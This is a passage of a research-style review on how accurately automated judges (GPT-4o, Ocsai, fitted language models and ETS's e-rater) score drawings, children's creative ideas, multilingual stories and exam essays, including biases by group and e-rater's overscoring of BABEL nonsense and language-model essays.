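Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues avoided most of these confounds in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (2026). They showed 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other adults. For each shape, participants had 45 seconds to imagine pictures based on it, then chose one and had up to two minutes to draw it on paper.

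The researchers then tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on these drawings so that its output would resemble them, and gave it the same shapes. In the "human-inspired" condition, but not the "self-guided" one, the prompt also included a participant's idea, such as a whale or a bridge. After the researchers removed pictures with text or colour, 1,000 remained, with 222 to 283 in each of the four groups.

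An online panel of 255 people rated the pictures from 1 to 7 on liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity. Each picture got about 30 ratings on each question. The researchers had GPT-4o rate every picture 30 times with the same instructions, and told neither the people nor the model anything about who had made the pictures.

People can still guess whether a person made a picture, and *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that they rate a work more favourably when they believe a person made it. But in a separate test by Rondini and colleagues, people had trouble telling the generated pictures from the drawn ones, so guessing probably didn't affect the group averages much.

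People rated the artists' drawings highest and the self-guided pictures lowest by a wide margin. They rated non-artists' drawings slightly above the human-inspired pictures, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). GPT-4o also rated the self-guided pictures lowest, but it separated the groups much less clearly, and its ratings did not differ significantly between people's pictures and the generator's overall (p = 0.15). Its ratings correlated weakly with people's on every question. The correlation was lowest for originality, at 0.13, which noise in the human ratings can't explain because their reliability was 0.80.

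Much of this seems to come from GPT-4o's inability to tell good pictures from bad ones, whoever made them. It also failed to separate the artists from the non-artists, both human groups. A judge with a correlation of 0.13 will give all the groups similar scores even if it has no preference for machines. But weak discrimination can't explain why GPT-4o scored the human-inspired pictures significantly higher than the other groups for originality and curiosity, while people placed them third. For that group and those two questions, it had a level bias in the machine's favour.

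GPT-4o's ratings came much closer to people's when the researchers included four example pictures in the prompt for each rating, one from each group, each with one person's rating. The correlations with people's ratings rose to between 0.57 and 0.68, and GPT-4o now ranked the four groups in the same order as people did. Computer Vision Center's *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research* (2026), a press release about the study, claims "unanimity among evaluators", which is true only of GPT-4o with examples.

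With the examples, GPT-4o is no longer an untrained judge of these producers, because every prompt included a rated self-guided picture. The model could learn from these that pictures in that style get low ratings. That alone would improve both the group averages and the correlation across all 1,000 pictures, even if GPT-4o did not get better at comparing pictures within a group.

### Whether a 4 from GPT-4o equals a 4 from a person

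Rondini and colleagues also checked whether people's scores and GPT-4o's measure the same thing. They used factor analysis, which treats a rater's answers to the five questions as signs of one overall impression. For a rater of type g, the answer to question j is

$$x_j = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta + \varepsilon_j$$

Here η is the overall impression of the picture and ε is noise. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the impression improves by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero.

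Measurement invariance means that these numbers are the same in every group being compared. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it necessary for valid comparisons between populations. The groups in that paper are the people and language models that take a test, whereas in Rondini and colleagues' study they are the raters.

If the loadings are equal, the same improvement in impression raises the answer by the same amount for people and GPT-4o, so researchers can compare how much their answers differ between pictures. If the intercepts are also equal, the same impression leads to the same answer, so researchers can compare averages too.

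Suppose the intercepts differ. For a drawing with η = 0, people might typically answer 3 for both originality and vividness, while GPT-4o answers 5 for originality and 3.5 for vividness. GPT-4o's answer is then two points higher on originality but only half a point higher on vividness, so no single correction fixes both. If GPT-4o instead added one point to every answer, and the loadings were similar across questions, the analysis could treat the increase as a better overall impression, and the intercepts could still be equal.

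Neither condition held when Rondini and colleagues compared people, GPT-4o and GPT-4o with examples. Forcing the loadings to be equal raised the measure of misfit by 4,907, and the next step raised it by another 94,935. By chance, each increase would be about 8. The paper describes the second step as a test of latent means (the groups' average impressions), but its eight degrees of freedom fit a test of equal intercepts. Holding five intercepts equal across three groups adds ten constraints, and leaving two group averages free reduces that to eight. A test of the averages themselves would have only two degrees of freedom.

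With 90,600 ratings, even trivial differences are enough to fail a test like this, and Rondini and colleagues consider the loadings numerically similar. But sample size can't explain why the second figure is 19 times the first, since both steps used the same ratings and number of constraints. The intercepts are evidently the bigger problem, so a 4 from GPT-4o doesn't mean the same thing as a 4 from a person.

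Rondini and colleagues also estimated an overall creativity score separately for each type of rater and found no difference in average score between the types (p = 0.99). This doesn't show that GPT-4o was as strict as people, because estimating the scores separately normally sets every type's average to zero, which removes differences in level much as z-scoring does. In the preprint of the same study, *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) compared the scores without this step and found GPT-4o's significantly higher for all four groups.

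Equal loadings and intercepts wouldn't have ruled out a bias toward machines either. If GPT-4o added a point to every answer about generated pictures only, that could appear in the analysis as a better impression of those pictures. Rondini and colleagues also made a more direct check and found that the gap between GPT-4o's answers and people's changed from one group of producers to another.

### Newer judges

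GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models would do. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation of 0.68 on Orwig and Beaty's sketches is much higher than any of GPT-4o's without examples, though the pictures were different. GPT-5.4 Mini's correlation on the same sketches was only 0.29, so a newer model isn't always a better judge.

Rondini and colleagues also used a dated image generator. PainterBench's raters placed 11 of 14 recent models above people, so a judge that favors machine drawings could look accurate on PainterBench but inaccurate on the drawings in Rondini and colleagues' study.

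No study appears to have repeated Rondini and colleagues' comparison using a current judge. Several have tested newer judges, but only on machine-made pictures. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the judge's rank correlations with people ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, about as high as people's correlations with one another. However, it was too lenient about unreadable text, misaligned layouts and similar flaws. This could bias a comparison with human work in favor of the machine-made pictures, because people rarely make those mistakes. *PixelBench* (2026) reports agreement of 0.51 and 0.55 between its judge and two groups of raters on pixel art made by language models.

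Automated measures can also underrate generated pictures. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared generated faces with photographs of real faces. For three recent generators, including Nano Banana Pro, people found the generated faces more attractive than the photographs, but the automated measures showed no advantage or a slight disadvantage.

Repeating Rondini and colleagues' comparison using a current judge would need no new human ratings, since each of their 1,000 pictures already has about 30. The most informative test would run the judge with no examples, then with rated examples of people's drawings only, then with examples that also include the generator's pictures. If the judge still overrated the generator's pictures in the second case but not the third, it would have the same weakness as a fitted scorer and would need rated examples of work from each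 new kind of producer.

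## Scoring children's written ideas

The most popular written test of creative potential is the alternate uses task, in which people name unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Most early work on scoring the answers by computer involved adults, and *Measuring Original Thinking in Elementary Students* (2020), an Institute of Education Sciences grant summary for a new school test, says researchers had tried the relevant text-scoring methods only with adults.

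Some automated scorers now agree well with human raters on children's answers, but they were probably trained on answers from children. A scorer reportedly trained on adults' answers did noticeably worse. The children's answers in that study were also in a different language and scored by different raters, so we can't tell whether age was the reason.

### Two ways to score an answer

The older method is semantic distance. Software records which words tend to occur together in a huge amount of ordinary text, then turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The originality score is the cosine distance between the prompt's list and the answer's, the same measure PainterBench applied to drawings. The method needs no human ratings, but it measures only how rarely two words go together. One child finished the sentence "At a sleepover, we..."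 with "Studied". The software scored this as highly original because sleepovers and studying seldom appear together in text, but three of five human judges thought it fairly ordinary.

The newer method fits a language model to human ratings. The best-known scorer of this kind is Ocsai, the text counterpart of the drawing scorer Ocsai-D. *Automated Assessment of Creativity in Multilingual Narratives*, by Luchini, Moosa and colleagues, summarises the original 2023 study, in which Peter Organisciak and colleagues used 27,217 rated answers to alternate uses tasks. The best model's scores for new answers correlated at 0.81 with the human ratings, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance.

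### How children's answers could mislead them

Spelling is the most obvious problem. A method that looks up each word finds nothing useful for "umbrela", whereas a language model can often work out what the child meant. It is hard to tell from published results how much this matters, because researchers tend to correct the spelling first. In *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, Dumas, Acar and colleagues report that before the judges and the software received the answers, one of the team read them all and corrected the spelling wherever the intended word was fairly clear. A school that uploads its pupils' uncorrected answers may get less accurate scores.

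Automated judges could score short answers too high or too low, depending on the method. Longer answers tend to get lower semantic distances, even after the software removes common words such as "the", so this method may overrate a child who writes a single word. Fitted language models show signs of giving elaborate answers higher scores, so they may underrate the same child. Two researchers using different methods could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether children are less original than adults.

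Children also know fewer words, and sometimes use them in different senses. The new school test tries to allow for this with a purpose-built collection of text for children, including 582 million words from children's books and 12.4 million from the subtitles of children's television. This probably helps, but adults wrote most of that text, so it's a better guide to what children read and hear than to how they write.

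A harder problem is that an idea can be familiar to adults but new to a child. Asked for a surprising use for a hat, an eight-year-old wrote "you cut off the shade part and it will look silly". Dumas and colleagues point out that the child may never have seen a hat without a brim. A scorer trained on adults' answers cannot account for that.

### What studies of children found

The new test is the Measure of Original Thinking for Elementary School (MOTES), which Acar, Dumas, Organisciak and Berthiaume published in 2024. For each of its 27 prompts, children give one surprising use, one surprising example of something (such as something loud) or one surprising end to a sentence.

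*Validating AI-Based Scoring of Divergent Thinking in Elementary School Children* (Hadas, Avital-Lev and Hershkovitz, 2025) compares Ocsai with GPT-4o, which was given instructions but not fine-tuned. Pupils at one Israeli school suggested 575 uses for a chair. Software translated their answers from Hebrew into English, and three creativity researchers rated a random 100 of them.

In *Automated Scoring of Scientific Creativity in German*, Goecke, DiStefano and colleagues studied older students' possible explanations for why a classroom might be 4°C warmer than it was 19 years earlier. They trained a multilingual language model on ratings of these answers.

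| Who wrote the answers | Language | Scorer | Had it learned from children? | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 387 US pupils, grades 3–5 (uses) | English | Ocsai | Probably | 0.79 |
| The same pupils (examples) | English | Ocsai | Probably | 0.91 |
| 106 Israeli pupils, grades 3–4 | Hebrew, translated | Ocsai | Reportedly not | 0.56 |
| The same pupils | Hebrew, translated | GPT-4o | Not fitted | 0.75 |
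| 1,272 students, grades 5–12 | German | Fitted language model | Yes | 0.80 |

Ocsai is a family of scorers, and Hadas and colleagues say that it learned from adults but don't specify which version they used. Open Creativity Scoring's *Score with Ocsai* lists a version that learned from additional tasks, including "complete the sentence". That format is uncommon elsewhere but is one of the three in MOTES, so some versions have probably learned from children's answers, perhaps including those of the children in this study.

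Ocsai's 0.56 could have several explanations other than a lack of training on children's responses, so the table doesn't establish that scorers need such training to work on children's ideas.

One possible explanation is chance. If the correlation was calculated from the 100 rated answers, its 95% interval is about 0.41 to 0.68, which is wide but still excludes 0.81.

Another explanation is that scorers usually do worse on a new study in another language. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Ocsai's correlations on Polish answers ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. If those answers came mostly from adults, a correlation of 0.56 would not be unusual even for adults' work.

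Translation alone may not be the problem. Luchini and colleagues' story scorers scored Hebrew stories about equally well in the original (0.76) and in translation (0.75). But fluent writers wrote those stories, and children's answers are probably harder to translate. A student who checked 1,000 translations for the German study found few inappropriate ones, mostly involving spelling errors, ambiguous phrasing or incomplete answers.

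Noise in the ratings must also explain some of the gap. Hadas and colleagues report a kappa of 0.28 for their three raters, which measures how often the raters chose exactly the same score, corrected for chance. They don't give the reliability of the raters' average, which is needed for Spearman's correction for noise. But GPT-4o's correlation of 0.75 implies that this reliability is at least about 0.56 (0.75²), so the correction would raise Ocsai's correlation from 0.56 to at most about 0.75. Noise could therefore account for much of the gap between 0.56 and 0.81, although correcting the 0.81 would raise it too.

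Ocsai did worse than GPT-4o on the same answers and ratings, and noise is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.19, even with only 100 answers. Hadas and colleagues had suspected that Ocsai might not generalise well to children. They may be right, but GPT-4o also had several advantages. Its prompt gave the children's grades and asked it to judge originality for their age. It received the answers in batches of up to 100, so it could identify common ideas. The researchers also averaged its scores over four runs.

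In the German study, by contrast, Ocsai agreed with human scores better than GPT-4 did on 49,391 answers from eight studies. GPT-4's prompt there contained only the object, one answer and a definition of creativity. GPT-4o's lead on the Israeli children's answers may therefore come more from its prompt than from any weakness in Ocsai. Running GPT-4o again on the children's answers, one at a time and with no mention of age, would help to test this.

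Goecke and colleagues' correlation of 0.80 shows that a scorer can learn to rate teenagers' ideas when it is trained on thousands of them. They split the answers at random, so the same student's ideas could be in both the training and test data. They report a single correlation for ages of roughly 11 to 18, so we can't tell whether the scorer did worse on the youngest students.

To isolate the effect of age, researchers would have to give adults and children the same prompts in the same language and have one panel rate all the answers together. They could then train one scorer on adults' answers and another on an equal number of children's, and test both on new answers from each group. Hadas and colleagues came closest to doing half of this when they tested Ocsai, a scorer reportedly trained on adults' answers, on children's answers. But they had no comparable adults and don't report the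 raters' average score, so their results can't show whether Ocsai scored the children too high or too low.

### When human judges disagree about younger children

Dumas and colleagues studied how consistently people score the MOTES answers. Five research assistants rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing anything about the child. The average of their ratings was fairly reliable (0.84), which implies a reliability of about 0.52 for a single judge. The judges ranked the answers similarly but often gave them different scores, and the figure was only 0.22 on a measure that required exact agreement.

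For each answer, the researchers calculated the variance of the five ratings and looked for what predicted it. Judges disagreed more about answers from younger children, longer answers, and answers that gave uses instead of examples or sentence endings. They also disagreed more about answers from Latinx children who were learning English. One such child gave "A gorilla barfing" as an example of something smelly, and the ratings ranged from 3 to 5. The judges may have differed on whether the gorilla was a new idea or a small change to a common one.

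Age had a small effect on the variance. The coefficient was −0.05 per year for boys' answers to the uses prompts, and close to zero for girls completing sentences once the model's other terms are added in. If the coefficients are on a log scale, as is usual in such models, −0.05 per year would make the variance about 22% higher for eight-year-olds than for twelve-year-olds.

If the judges' disagreement is random error, and originality varies equally at every age, then by a rough estimate even a perfect scorer's correlation with the five judges' average could reach only about 0.91 for eight-year-olds and 0.93 for twelve-year-olds. This disagreement is worth correcting for, but its effect is far too small to explain a drop like Ocsai's.

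The evidence on English learners is weaker. The analysis found no overall effect for them, only the one for Latinx children, with a coefficient of 0.04. It treated every answer as independent, although each child gave up to 27. This makes effects that depend on the child look more certain than they are, and this one was not highly significant to begin with (p = 0.011). In the University of Georgia's *AI could improve assessments of childhood creativity*, Dumas says that students who were more likely to be bilingual seemed harder to rate "over and over again". The pattern may well exist, but the published model only weakly supports it.

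These disagreements matter beyond testing because developers train automated scorers on ratings like these. Random disagreement averages out over many answers, so it doesn't raise or lower a group's scores overall. But it makes the ratings harder to learn from, so a scorer needs more examples from groups whose work judges find hard to rate, which are often the groups with the fewest examples.

A misunderstanding that all the judges share is worse, because studying their disagreements can't reveal it. If all five judges mistake an English learner's phrase for a more ordinary idea than the child meant, their reliability will look good, and the scorer will learn to give similar phrases low scores. Asking the children what they meant could reveal the error.

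### Original compared with whom?

Even perfect agreement among judges would leave open whether they should compare a child's idea with other children's ideas or with everyone's.

Dumas and colleagues' judges in effect used the first standard. They looked through all the children's answers to a prompt before rating them, and were told to use mostly 2, 3 and 4. The average rating was 2.99, so a 3 meant typical for these children. If another panel rated adults' answers the same way, a 3 would mean typical for adults, and the same idea could deserve different scores in the two sets.

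A scorer that learns from both sets without being told the writer's age has to compromise. For a given answer x, its best prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x) = w\,\bar{y}_{\text{adults}}(x) + (1-w)\,\bar{y}_{\text{children}}(x)$$

where the two ȳ terms are the average ratings that x receives in each set, and w is the share of training examples of x that came from adults. Suppose that using a brick as a doorstop gets 1.5 from the adults' panel and 2.5 from the children's panel, and that 90% of the examples come from adults. The scorer will give it 1.6, which is 0.9 too low by the children's standard. Adding a few children's answers to a large adult collection would therefore do little to remove this level bias.

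Other scorers build in a common standard more directly. Goecke and colleagues merged identical answers before fitting the model, so an eleven-year-old and an eighteen-year-old who gave the same reason would get the same score. According to Open Creativity Scoring, its newest version gives equivalent answers the same score across languages. Its web form has settings for language and task type, but not for age.

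Whether ideas are scored by adults' or children's standards can change their ranking as well as their scores. For example, children may often suggest using a chair as a spaceship and seldom as a doorstop, while adults do the reverse. The spaceship would then be the more original idea by adults' standards and the less original by children's. Adding a constant to every score could not correct for this, because the ranking would stay the same.

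The right standard depends on the purpose. A school choosing pupils for a gifted programme will usually want to compare children of the same age. A psychologist studying how originality develops needs one standard for all ages, because rating each age separately would put every age group near 3 and hide any growth.

In one study, GPT-4o's average score for the children was 1.83, and no child averaged more than 3.61. Hadas and colleagues note that earlier work with adults had produced scores above 4, and suggest that the lower scores reflect children's development. But their prompt told GPT-4o not to apply adult standards and defined a 5 as an idea that very few children would have, so low scores can't show that children are less original than adults. GPT-4o may just be a harsh marker, or averaging each child's answers may have hidden the highest scores.

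A reasonable compromise is to score everyone on a common scale and then compare each child with others of the same age. This would also cancel a bias that shifts all eight-year-olds' scores equally. It would not help English learners if the scorer underrates them relative to their classmates, which is a serious gap in a test that schools may use for gifted screening. One aim of MOTES was to make that screening cheap enough to reach more minority and low-income students.

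The answer also depends on who judges. Dumas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which teachers, researchers and undergraduates rated sixth-graders' answers. Teachers gave the highest ratings and researchers the lowest, although the level of agreement within each group was similar across the three. A scorer fitted to researchers' ratings would therefore seem strict to a teacher. Dumas and colleagues suggest trying children as judges, which would be the most direct way to find out what surprises a child.

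### Eleven languages instead of two age groups

Luchini and colleagues faced the same question of standards across languages instead of ages. Their scorer rates five-sentence stories. They collected between 140 and 152 stories in each of 11 languages, all using the words "pen", "paper" and "write", and added several hundred more in English. A separate panel of fluent speakers rated the stories in each language.

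A single multilingual model, fitted to stories in all 11 languages, reached correlations from 0.72 for Chinese to 0.87 for English and Polish. Noise in the ratings doesn't fully explain that range. The rating panels' reliabilities ran from 0.75 to 0.88. Even if the Chinese panel was the least reliable and the English panel the most reliable, correcting for noise would still leave correlations of 0.83 for Chinese and 0.93 for English.

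The amount of training data doesn't explain it either. English made up over a third of the training stories and Polish only about 6%, but the scorer did equally well on both. Luchini and colleagues found that the Polish stories were more alike than the stories in any other language, so the Polish test stories may have been unusually similar to the ones the scorer was trained on.

Translating everything into English gave similar results overall, but it raised the correlation for Chinese from 0.72 to 0.82 and lowered the correlation for Arabic from 0.83 to 0.73.

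Story length is comparable to the amount of ink in a drawing. Its correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.63 across languages and was highest for English. A scorer trained mainly on English stories could easily reward length too much in other languages. The fitted models predicted the ratings much better than length alone did in every language, but they could still give length more weight than the raters did.

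The results are good evidence that one scorer can work for many groups when it is trained on all of them. They don't show how well it would score a twelfth language, because all eleven languages in the test were also in the training data. Luchini and colleagues could test this with their existing data by leaving each language out of training in turn and then testing the scorer on it.

It is also unclear whether the scorer is too generous to some languages. If the Italian stories got higher ratings than the German ones, either the stories were better or the Italian panel was more lenient, and the scorer would have learned to reproduce the difference either way. Bilingual raters who scored stories in two languages could separate the two explanations.

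## Essay scoring engines on second-language writers and machine-written essays

Testing companies have used automated scorers on exam essays since the 1990s, so essays offer a longer record than drawings or creativity tests. The best-documented scorer is e-rater, made by Educational Testing Service (ETS), which also produces the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On ordinary exam essays, e-rater agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with one another. But it has clearly overscored essays from mainland China and essays written by language models. Scorers built on language models make different errors, sometimes giving scores that are too low.

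### From features to a score

Attali and Burstein explain in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that engines like e-rater score essays using approximations or likely correlates of the qualities that a human rater judges directly. E-rater counts errors in grammar, word usage and mechanics (such as punctuation), measures average word length, and divides the essay into discourse units, such as an introduction or a supporting point. The score is a weighted sum of these features, and ETS chooses the weights by regression on human ratings of a large set of essays.

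Two of the features contain the essay's length. "Organisation" is the logarithm of the number of discourse units, N, and "development" is the logarithm of their average length. If the essay has W words, then

$$\log N + \log\frac{W}{N} = \log W$$

As long as both features have positive weights, a writer can raise the score just by writing more. Length is a shortcut for scoring essays, just as the amount of ink is for drawings, because better writers tend to produce more in the time allowed.

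The features work well on new topics. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research summaries, includes a study that fitted the weights on all essay topics but one, then scored essays on the remaining topic. On the GRE's "issue" task, which asks for an opinion on a general question, e-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with one human rater's, compared with 0.74 for a second human rater. On TOEFL essays the figures were 0.76 and 0.70. An engine can agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does because its scores add no random error.

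The study also tried adding two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of high- and low-scoring essays on the same topic. They made almost no difference, and the study concluded that raters hadn't given content much weight. Another explanation is that students who write clean, well-organised prose usually produce good content too, so measures of form also predict ratings of content. If so, e-rater should fail on writers whose prose is fluent but whose content is poor.

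### Mainland China and the other exceptions

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, summarise their 2012 study of GRE essay scores by gender, ethnicity and country. For most groups, the e-rater scoring engine and human raters gave almost the same average scores. The large exception was mainland China, where issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters on a six-point scale. On the "argument" task, which asks for a critique of a short argument, e-rater scored African American test-takers lower than human raters did, but the gap was smaller (about 3.1 against 3.3).

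Another ETS study in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, which used more than 750,000 GRE essays, found gaps as large as 0.60 standard deviations for China and 0.18 for African American test-takers. ETS had set a limit of 0.10 for any group.

Bridgeman and his co-authors suspect that coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. Human raters mark such passages down as off topic, but e-rater scores them as good prose. The gap was much smaller in Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland, and smaller on the argument task, where generic text is harder to fit in. Both findings support the explanation, but it is still a guess about what the essays contained. The pattern was also broader on TOEFL, where e-rater inflated scores for students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as mainland China, according to a 2012 study described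 by The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found a more general reason why e-rater would score memorised text too high. Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater computes a weighted sum of all its features. A rater may give an essay that ignores the question a 2 at most, however good its grammar. E-rater might give the same essay a 4, because good grammar and long paragraphs can make up for a weakness elsewhere.

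None of this explains the African American gap, and Bridgeman and his co-authors give no reason for it. E-rater may count features of dialect as errors that human raters overlook, or the human raters may have been lenient. Ramineni and Williamson leave open whether such differences reflect faults in e-rater, human scoring or both.

### The gap between groups and the gap between scorers

A difference between groups' average machine scores may reflect a real difference in their work, so testing for level bias requires comparing machine and human scores within each group, as with the drawings by children and DALL-E 2. The Hechinger Report describes a 2024 experiment in which Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, on a scale from 1 to 6. Asian American students received the highest average from GPT-4o, 3.2, but were also the most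 underrated relative to human raters, who gave them an average of 4.3. That gap was 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students.

GPT-4o scored Asian American students' essays 1.1 points lower on average than human raters did, compared with 0.9 points lower for all essays. The gap may be larger for these students because raters gave their essays higher scores, and GPT-4o rarely gives high scores. It gave three essays a 6, while the raters gave 732. The raters averaged 3.7 overall and 4.3 for Asian American students, and GPT-4o averaged 2.8 overall. If GPT-4o's scores were spread only two-thirds as widely as the raters' scores, its average for Asian American students would be 2.8 + ⅔ × 0.6 = 3.2, which is the published figure. A direct test would take only essays that raters had given the same score, such as a 5, and check whether GPT-4o scored the Asian American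 students' essays lower than the rest. The consequence for the students is the same under either explanation, but rescaling everyone's scores would fix only a problem with the spread, not a reaction to how one group writes.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, compared human and machine scores for middle-school pupils' written science answers. They measured the gap between English learners and other pupils in each set of scores, then took the difference between the two gaps. They found no bias and no distortion of the gap when the training data included about 30,000 English learners, or even about 1,000, but found possible cause for concern with about 200. Facts probably matter more than prose in science answers, so 1,000 may not be enough for essays.

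### First languages and a scorer built on Gemma

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, July 2026) tested Gemma 3, Google's open-weight language model, on essays by second-language writers. The model was fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays on two topics, then used to score 12,100 TOEFL essays on eight other topics, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. The public data give only a band for each essay: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5).

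The scorer chose the right band 78% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, and did about equally well on all eight topics. But within each band, it scored essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, whereas e-rater scored Chinese test-takers too high.

Gayed stresses that this could be bias or a real difference that the bands hide. A rough calculation suggests that it's some of each. Raters put 43% of the European-language essays in the high band but only 22% of the East Asian ones, so the European essays in the medium band probably lie nearer its top. The ratings also contain noise. In a group with average quality μ, the expected true quality of an essay with rating x is

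$$E[q \mid x] = \mu + \rho\,(x - \mu)$$

where ρ is the reliability of the ratings. Two essays with the same rating therefore differ in expected quality if they come from groups with different averages. The table assumes that quality follows a bell curve in each region. It also assumes a reliability of 0.82, which follows from the correlation of 0.70 between two TOEFL raters.

| Band | European minus East Asian, Gayed's scorer | Expected from an accurate, unbiased scorer |
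|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | about 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.33 | about 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | about 0.24 |

On these assumptions, bias would account for about half of the gap in the lower two bands, or 0.1 to 0.2 points, and very little of the gap in the high band. The calculation also assumes that the human raters treated both regions alike. The original half-point scores would settle the question, but ETS hasn't released them.

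Having more writers from a group in the training data didn't seem to help. Chinese speakers wrote 83 of the 480 training essays, more than any other group in the test, but still scored below average for their bands, while Italian speakers, who wrote five, scored about average. Across the 11 languages, the number of training essays was not reliably related to the offset. However, 83 essays is far fewer than the 1,000 English learners who were enough in Guo and colleagues' study.

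The pattern also appears with GPT-3.5. Gayed cites Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who fitted that model to essays from the same collection and tested it on four of the language groups. It scored all four groups higher than the human raters did, with the largest gap for German speakers, who also have the largest positive offset in Gayed's results. But both studies use the same human ratings, so if the raters scored German speakers too low, both models would appear to score them too high.

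### Does the model recognise the writer?

A language model may be able to infer a writer's background without being told. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o whether the writers of about 5,600 American school essays were native English speakers. It was right roughly 80% of the time. GPT-4o also scored the essays in separate sessions, with three scored examples in the prompt.

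Among writers whose background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its average scoring error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the other writers, the two groups' average errors were almost the same. The published measures show how large these errors were, but not clearly whether the scores were too high or too low.

Yang and colleagues connect the larger errors with the model's ability to recognise non-native writers. But the essays that are easiest to recognise are probably those with the most visible second-language features, such as missing articles. GPT-4o may weight those features differently from human raters, which would make their scores differ most on these essays even if the model did not recognise the writers as non-native. The result also depends heavily on one topic, distance learning, which supplied two-thirds of the non-native essays.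 On at least two of the other five topics, the difference was reversed.

To separate these explanations, researchers could correct missing articles and similar slips in some essays without changing the argument. In other essays, they could add a sentence that reveals the writer's first language. If only the corrections changed GPT-4o's errors, recognition of the writer's first language would not be the cause.

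### Nonsense that scored well

ETS knew early on that people could exploit e-rater's features. In a 2001 study that Wendler and Bridgeman's collection summarises, Donald Powers and colleagues invited 27 people, including professors of linguistics and ETS's own writing specialists, to write essays that would fool it. The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of their 63 essays, and it overrated 26 of those. Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked best. Although e-rater had not changed, its correlation with the human raters fell to about 0.4 on these essays, while the two human raters' scores still correlated at 0.82.

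Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, later automated the trick with his BABEL generator. It turns three keywords into a grammatical essay that makes almost no sense, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*. His website, *BABEL Generator*, lists e-rater's scores for 38 of these essays, 19 for each of the GRE's two tasks. Another essay got a 0, meaning it was off topic or otherwise unscorable, and a warning that it was too long.

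Perelman explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the generator was meant to show that students could get a high score from any of several engines by putting the features the engines reward into any essay, however incoherent. This doesn't establish how many students could write such prose under exam conditions, and on the real GRE a human rater would also read the essay.

When BABEL appeared, e-rater already had filters that flagged essays that were repetitive, had an unusual length or shared little vocabulary with the question. On the issue task, these filters caught 96% of the essays that human raters had given a 0. To catch memorised text, ETS had also built software that found passages closely matching another test-taker's essay. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, then added a detector for BABEL essays. According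 to their 2023 patent, the method trains a classifier on a mix of nonsense and good-faith essays.

Perelman objects that detecting BABEL essays solves a problem that doesn't exist, because BABEL was a research tool that no student could use in an exam. He has a point, since a detector that recognises one generator's output doesn't change the scoring formula, and fluent but empty prose from another source may look nothing like BABEL's.

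### Essays by language models

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models write 2,000 essays on two GRE issue topics. Both e-rater and professional GRE raters scored the essays, and the human raters did not know that any were machine-written.

| Model | Raters' mean | E-rater's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
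| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Bard, Vicuna, Mistral and Koala | 3.79 to 4.02 | 4.45 to 4.71 | +0.66 to +0.69 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

E-rater scored every model too high, and most of them by more than half a point, on a test that reports scores in half-point steps. But it ranked the ten models as the raters did, except for swapping the top two, so the rank correlation of 0.99 does not reflect the overscoring.

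The e-rater engine was much less useful for comparing essays by the same model. Human raters split GPT-4's essays almost evenly between 4s and 5s, while e-rater gave 98% of them a 5.

The largest error was on essays by the first version of Llama, which its developers had not trained to follow instructions. Raters gave most of these essays a 1 or a 2, while e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. Scoring engines also overrated essays from BABEL, which, unlike Llama, was designed to fool them.

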